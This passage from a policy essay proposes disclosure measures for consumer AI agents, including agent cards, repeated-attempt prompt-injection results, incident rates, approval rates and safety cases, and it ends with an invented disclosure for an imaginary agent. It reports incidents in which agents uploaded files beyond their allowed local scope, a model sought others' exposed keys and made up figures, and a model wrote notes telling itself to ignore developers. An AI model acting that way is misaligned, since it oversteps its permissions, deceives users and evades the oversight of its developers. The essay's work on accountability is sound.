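A system card for the agent, or agent card, would show how the model behaves once it has a memory, connected accounts and approval rules. Staufer and colleagues list a dozen formats for documenting AI, including datasheets, audit cards and "AI nutrition facts", but say that only the agent cards in their own index and its predecessor deal specifically with agents. Those cards contain only public information, and companies' legal documents don't supply the rest. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, for example, covers frontier models as California and EU law define them.

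A company could make its agent look safer by testing a more cautious version than the one it sells, with memory turned off or an approval request at every step. It could also test the agent on imitation websites that lack the pop-ups and misleading buttons of real ones. A good card would give results for the default settings and describe the test sites. The company would also need to update the card when it added an important feature, such as the ability to sign in to websites with saved passwords.

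Prompt-injection results would be much more useful if companies reported them after one, ten and 100 attempts at the same goal. Two agents might each resist 98% of first attempts, but after 100 attempts testers might have beaten one in 10% of scenarios and the other in 80%. A persistent attacker would be far more likely to get through the second agent. If both companies published only first-attempt results, customers would think the agents were equally safe.

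A company can most easily exaggerate its agent's safety by testing it against weak attackers. It could use old attacks that the model has already seen in training, or give testers only an afternoon and no information about the defences. It could also leave out attacks that succeeded in an unusual way. The results would be more credible if outside testers wrote new attacks and knew how the safeguards worked. The company wouldn't have to publish the attacks themselves, so the results would be of little help to criminals.

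### Counts of incidents and approvals

OpenAI has made some progress towards reporting incidents regularly. On 16 September 2026, its *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out how the company would track, investigate and disclose misalignment, meaning model behavior that departs from people's intentions. OpenAI released six reports of recent cases with the framework. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes one in which agents uploaded a workbook to public file-hosting services, although their instructions were to use only local files. In another, a model searched public code for other people's exposed access keys, failed to get the data it was looking for and made up earnings figures instead. Someone who trusts a personal agent with a tax return would want to know how often it does either of these things.

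Under the framework, any employee can flag a case for review by the safety and alignment teams. OpenAI says it will publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations have no such deadline. Employees who think OpenAI should disclose an incident but are overruled can take the matter to senior leaders.

The deadlines are an improvement on a promise to be open, but outsiders can't check them without knowing when OpenAI discovered each case and when it assigned the case to a track. OpenAI says the slow track will generally be for complex cases involving third parties, so the public may wait longest to hear about the incidents most likely to have harmed someone outside the company. OpenAI could publish the date of discovery with every report, so that readers could at least see how long disclosure took.

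Outsiders also need a denominator to interpret an incident count. Fried and Sabin report that an unreleased model in the Astra family wrote jailbreak-like instructions into summaries of its work, telling itself to ignore messages from developers. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. To work out a rate, readers would need to know how many summaries OpenAI had examined, as with the employee posts about Muse. For a consumer agent, a company could publish serious incidents per million actions, with separate figures for payments, messages and deleted files.

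A company could easily lower its rate of incidents per action by looking for incidents less carefully or by dividing each task into more actions, neither of which would make the agent safer. Wheatley reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack on Hugging Face until Hugging Face told it several weeks later. A count made before then would have left out the most serious case of the year. Koch says that OpenAI also kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. Publishing how many planted errors the monitoring had caught would make it harder for a company to benefit from careless monitoring.

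Good monitoring can take a lot of computing power. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. A company could reduce the overhead by monitoring a random sample of an agent's actions, but a sample would miss most of the very rare failures. The company would also need the user's consent before its staff read private messages.

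Voluntary reports are useful partly because incident laws cover so little. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that misalignment that causes no security breach or measurable harm may not fit any category in the EU's code of practice. One example is the incident in which OpenAI's agents filled a dormant wiki with posts. Such cases can give early warning of worse ones.

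Standard forms will help only if their questions call for numbers. The reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative, includes a question about whether companies use incident reports to help identify risks. One company's whole answer was "yes", in a response published in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. That may well be true, but it doesn't help a reader tell a careful company from a careless one. A better form would have companies report how many incidents they found, among how many actions, and what they changed afterwards.

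Companies could also publish approval rates, the share of an agent's requests that users accept, and override rates, how often users stop or undo its actions. These figures would help show whether approval steps work. If 2% of an agent's requests contained a serious error and users refused only 1% of all requests, at least half of the errors would get through. A high approval rate could mean that the agent was excellent or that people had stopped reading. To tell the difference, a company could plant errors in requests to volunteers and measure how many they caught. A company could inflate its approval rate by asking about trivial matters, so it should report the rates for payments and messages separately.

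### Conditions for wider access and records of changes

If a company publishes its conditions for expansion before a stage begins, outsiders can check whether it keeps to them and whether the stage is large enough to test them. A company that promises a failure rate below 1 in 10 million can't demonstrate it with 6 million actions, even if none fail. It would need 30 million actions without a failure, or about 50,000 users each taking 20 actions a day for a month.

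The most obvious way for a company to game its published conditions for expanding an agent's rollout is to choose a limit that the agent has already met in private. It could also count only the failures that users complain about, or call the next expansion a "preview" and say that the conditions don't apply. An outside evaluator who saw the private results beforehand could say whether the limit was demanding. The main drawback of publishing conditions is that the company may have to delay a launch in front of its competitors, but the possibility of delay is also why the conditions would be worth having. OpenAI accepted such a delay with GPT-6.1 Astra, but the public never learned what score the model had needed.

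A dated change log would help outsiders connect faults with their causes. Suppose an agent starts sending people imaginary bank balances on 3 November, and the log shows that the company rewrote the agent's built-in instructions on 2 November. Outsiders would have reason to suspect the rewrite, and would know that tests from October might no longer apply. An entry such as "improvements and bug fixes" would be too vague to help. The log should cover changes to the model, the built-in instructions, the default permissions and the safeguards, even when the version number stays the same.

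Outsiders can already track changes to a company's public safety documents. On 5 September, ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) logged edits to two OpenAI system cards and the company's Frontier Governance Framework, and labelled all three changes "Low". Such tracking makes it harder for a company to delete a promise unnoticed, but it can't detect changes to an agent's hidden instructions or to the rules of its approval step.

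### Safety cases for agents

A safety case is the kind of reasoned argument that Google DeepMind requires for models at a critical level. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties such an argument to the context in which a company deploys a system, so a personal agent would need its own. The main claim might be that the agent makes fewer than one in a million purchases without the user's approval. The company would argue that every purchase goes through a separate check, that the check blocks any purchase the user hasn't approved, and that the approval request shows the right price and seller. It would give evidence for each step, and a critic could look for the weakest one.

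A safety case can reveal problems that a list of safeguards would not. Suppose a classifier and a second check each miss one harmful action in 100. If their mistakes were independent, only one in 10,000 would get past both. But if they use similar models, the same cleverly worded web page might fool both, and the combined miss rate could be close to one in 100. A company writing a safety case would have to justify assuming that the mistakes are independent. This matters for agents such as Muse and dots, whose makers rely on several layers of protection.

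On 28 September 2026, the day OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any frontier run of reinforcement learning continues. Ideally, these documents would meet the standard of a safety case. The company described that standard as an "aspirational north star" because new abilities make AI models harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

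According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, OpenAI's AI training safety guidelines include some strong internal checks. A second staff member looks for weaknesses in the safety argument and separately assesses the risk in a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the training run. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the argument, OpenAI must be ready to pause every run it affects. Auditors should get enough access to verify the argument, and OpenAI should publish its findings after investigating a serious incident. The company was still implementing the guidelines when it announced them.

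The individual vetoes are stricter than OpenAI's rules for releasing products, which leave the final decision to the chief executive or a delegate. But the guidelines cover training, so OpenAI could have followed all of them and still opened dots to more subscribers without writing a safety case for dots.

The dissent report is the part most worth copying for consumer agents, especially if a company published it with its reply. It would work only if its writer felt free to disagree. According to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. Her dismissal may have made it harder to feel free to disagree.

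A company could weaken a safety case by choosing a claim that is easy to defend. It might prove that an agent never spends money without approval but omit that it often sends private details to the wrong shop. Outsiders would notice this more easily if they could read the safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that governments encourage companies to share their safety cases and consider using them to assess compliance with future rules. A company could publish the main claims, the evidence for each and the objections while keeping the details of its defences confidential.

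### A model disclosure for an imaginary agent

Porter is an imaginary personal agent, and all the figures below are invented. Its maker gave it to 10,000 people for 30 days, and it took 6 million actions. The disclosure gives a 95% upper bound for each kind of harm, treating actions as independent and allowing for failures that the monitoring missed. For example, the monitoring detected seven failures in 1.5 million messages and forms, which is consistent with an expected number of detected failures of up to about 13. The monitoring caught 70% of planted errors, so the company divides 13 by 0.7 to get an upper bound of about 19 failures, or 1 in 80,000 messages and forms.

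| Subject | What the company publishes |
|---|---|
| Product | Porter 3.2 on default settings, with mail, calendar, browser and payments connected |
| Trial | 1 to 30 March; 10,000 adult volunteers; 6 million actions |
| Changes during the trial | On 14 March, we stopped Porter from reading phone notifications by default. Our full data list the 2.6 million earlier actions separately. |
| Purchases without approval | None in 90,000 purchases. We matched every card charge with an approval. Upper bound: 1 in 30,000. |
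| Private information sent to the wrong recipient | We found 7 cases in 1.5 million messages and forms. Our monitoring caught 140 of 200 planted errors, so the real number was probably about 10. Upper bound: 1 in 80,000. |
| Files or messages lost for good | We found none in 240,000 deletions. Our monitoring caught 70% of planted errors. Upper bound: 1 in 56,000. |
| Prompt injection | Twelve outside testers who knew our defences spent 40 hours each on 50 scenarios. They succeeded in 1 scenario at the first attempt, 4 within ten attempts and 11 within 100. |
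| Approval requests | Users accepted 96% of 310,000 requests. In a separate trial, volunteers caught 340 of 500 planted errors. |
| Outside checks | Two laboratories can inspect our failure records and run 1,000 test accounts each. We list their names and funding on our website. They publish without our approval, but give us up to 90 days to fix a security flaw. |
| What we did not test | Languages other than English; notes that Porter keeps for more than 30 days; computers that several people share |
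| Conditions for expanding to 100,000 users, which we published on 1 February | Upper bounds below 1 in 25,000 for purchases, 1 in 100,000 for private information and 1 in 50,000 for deletions. Testers succeed in no more than 5 of 50 prompt-injection scenarios within 100 attempts. |
| Decision on 6 April | Porter missed the conditions for private information and prompt injection. We will keep it at 10,000 users while we test version 3.3. |
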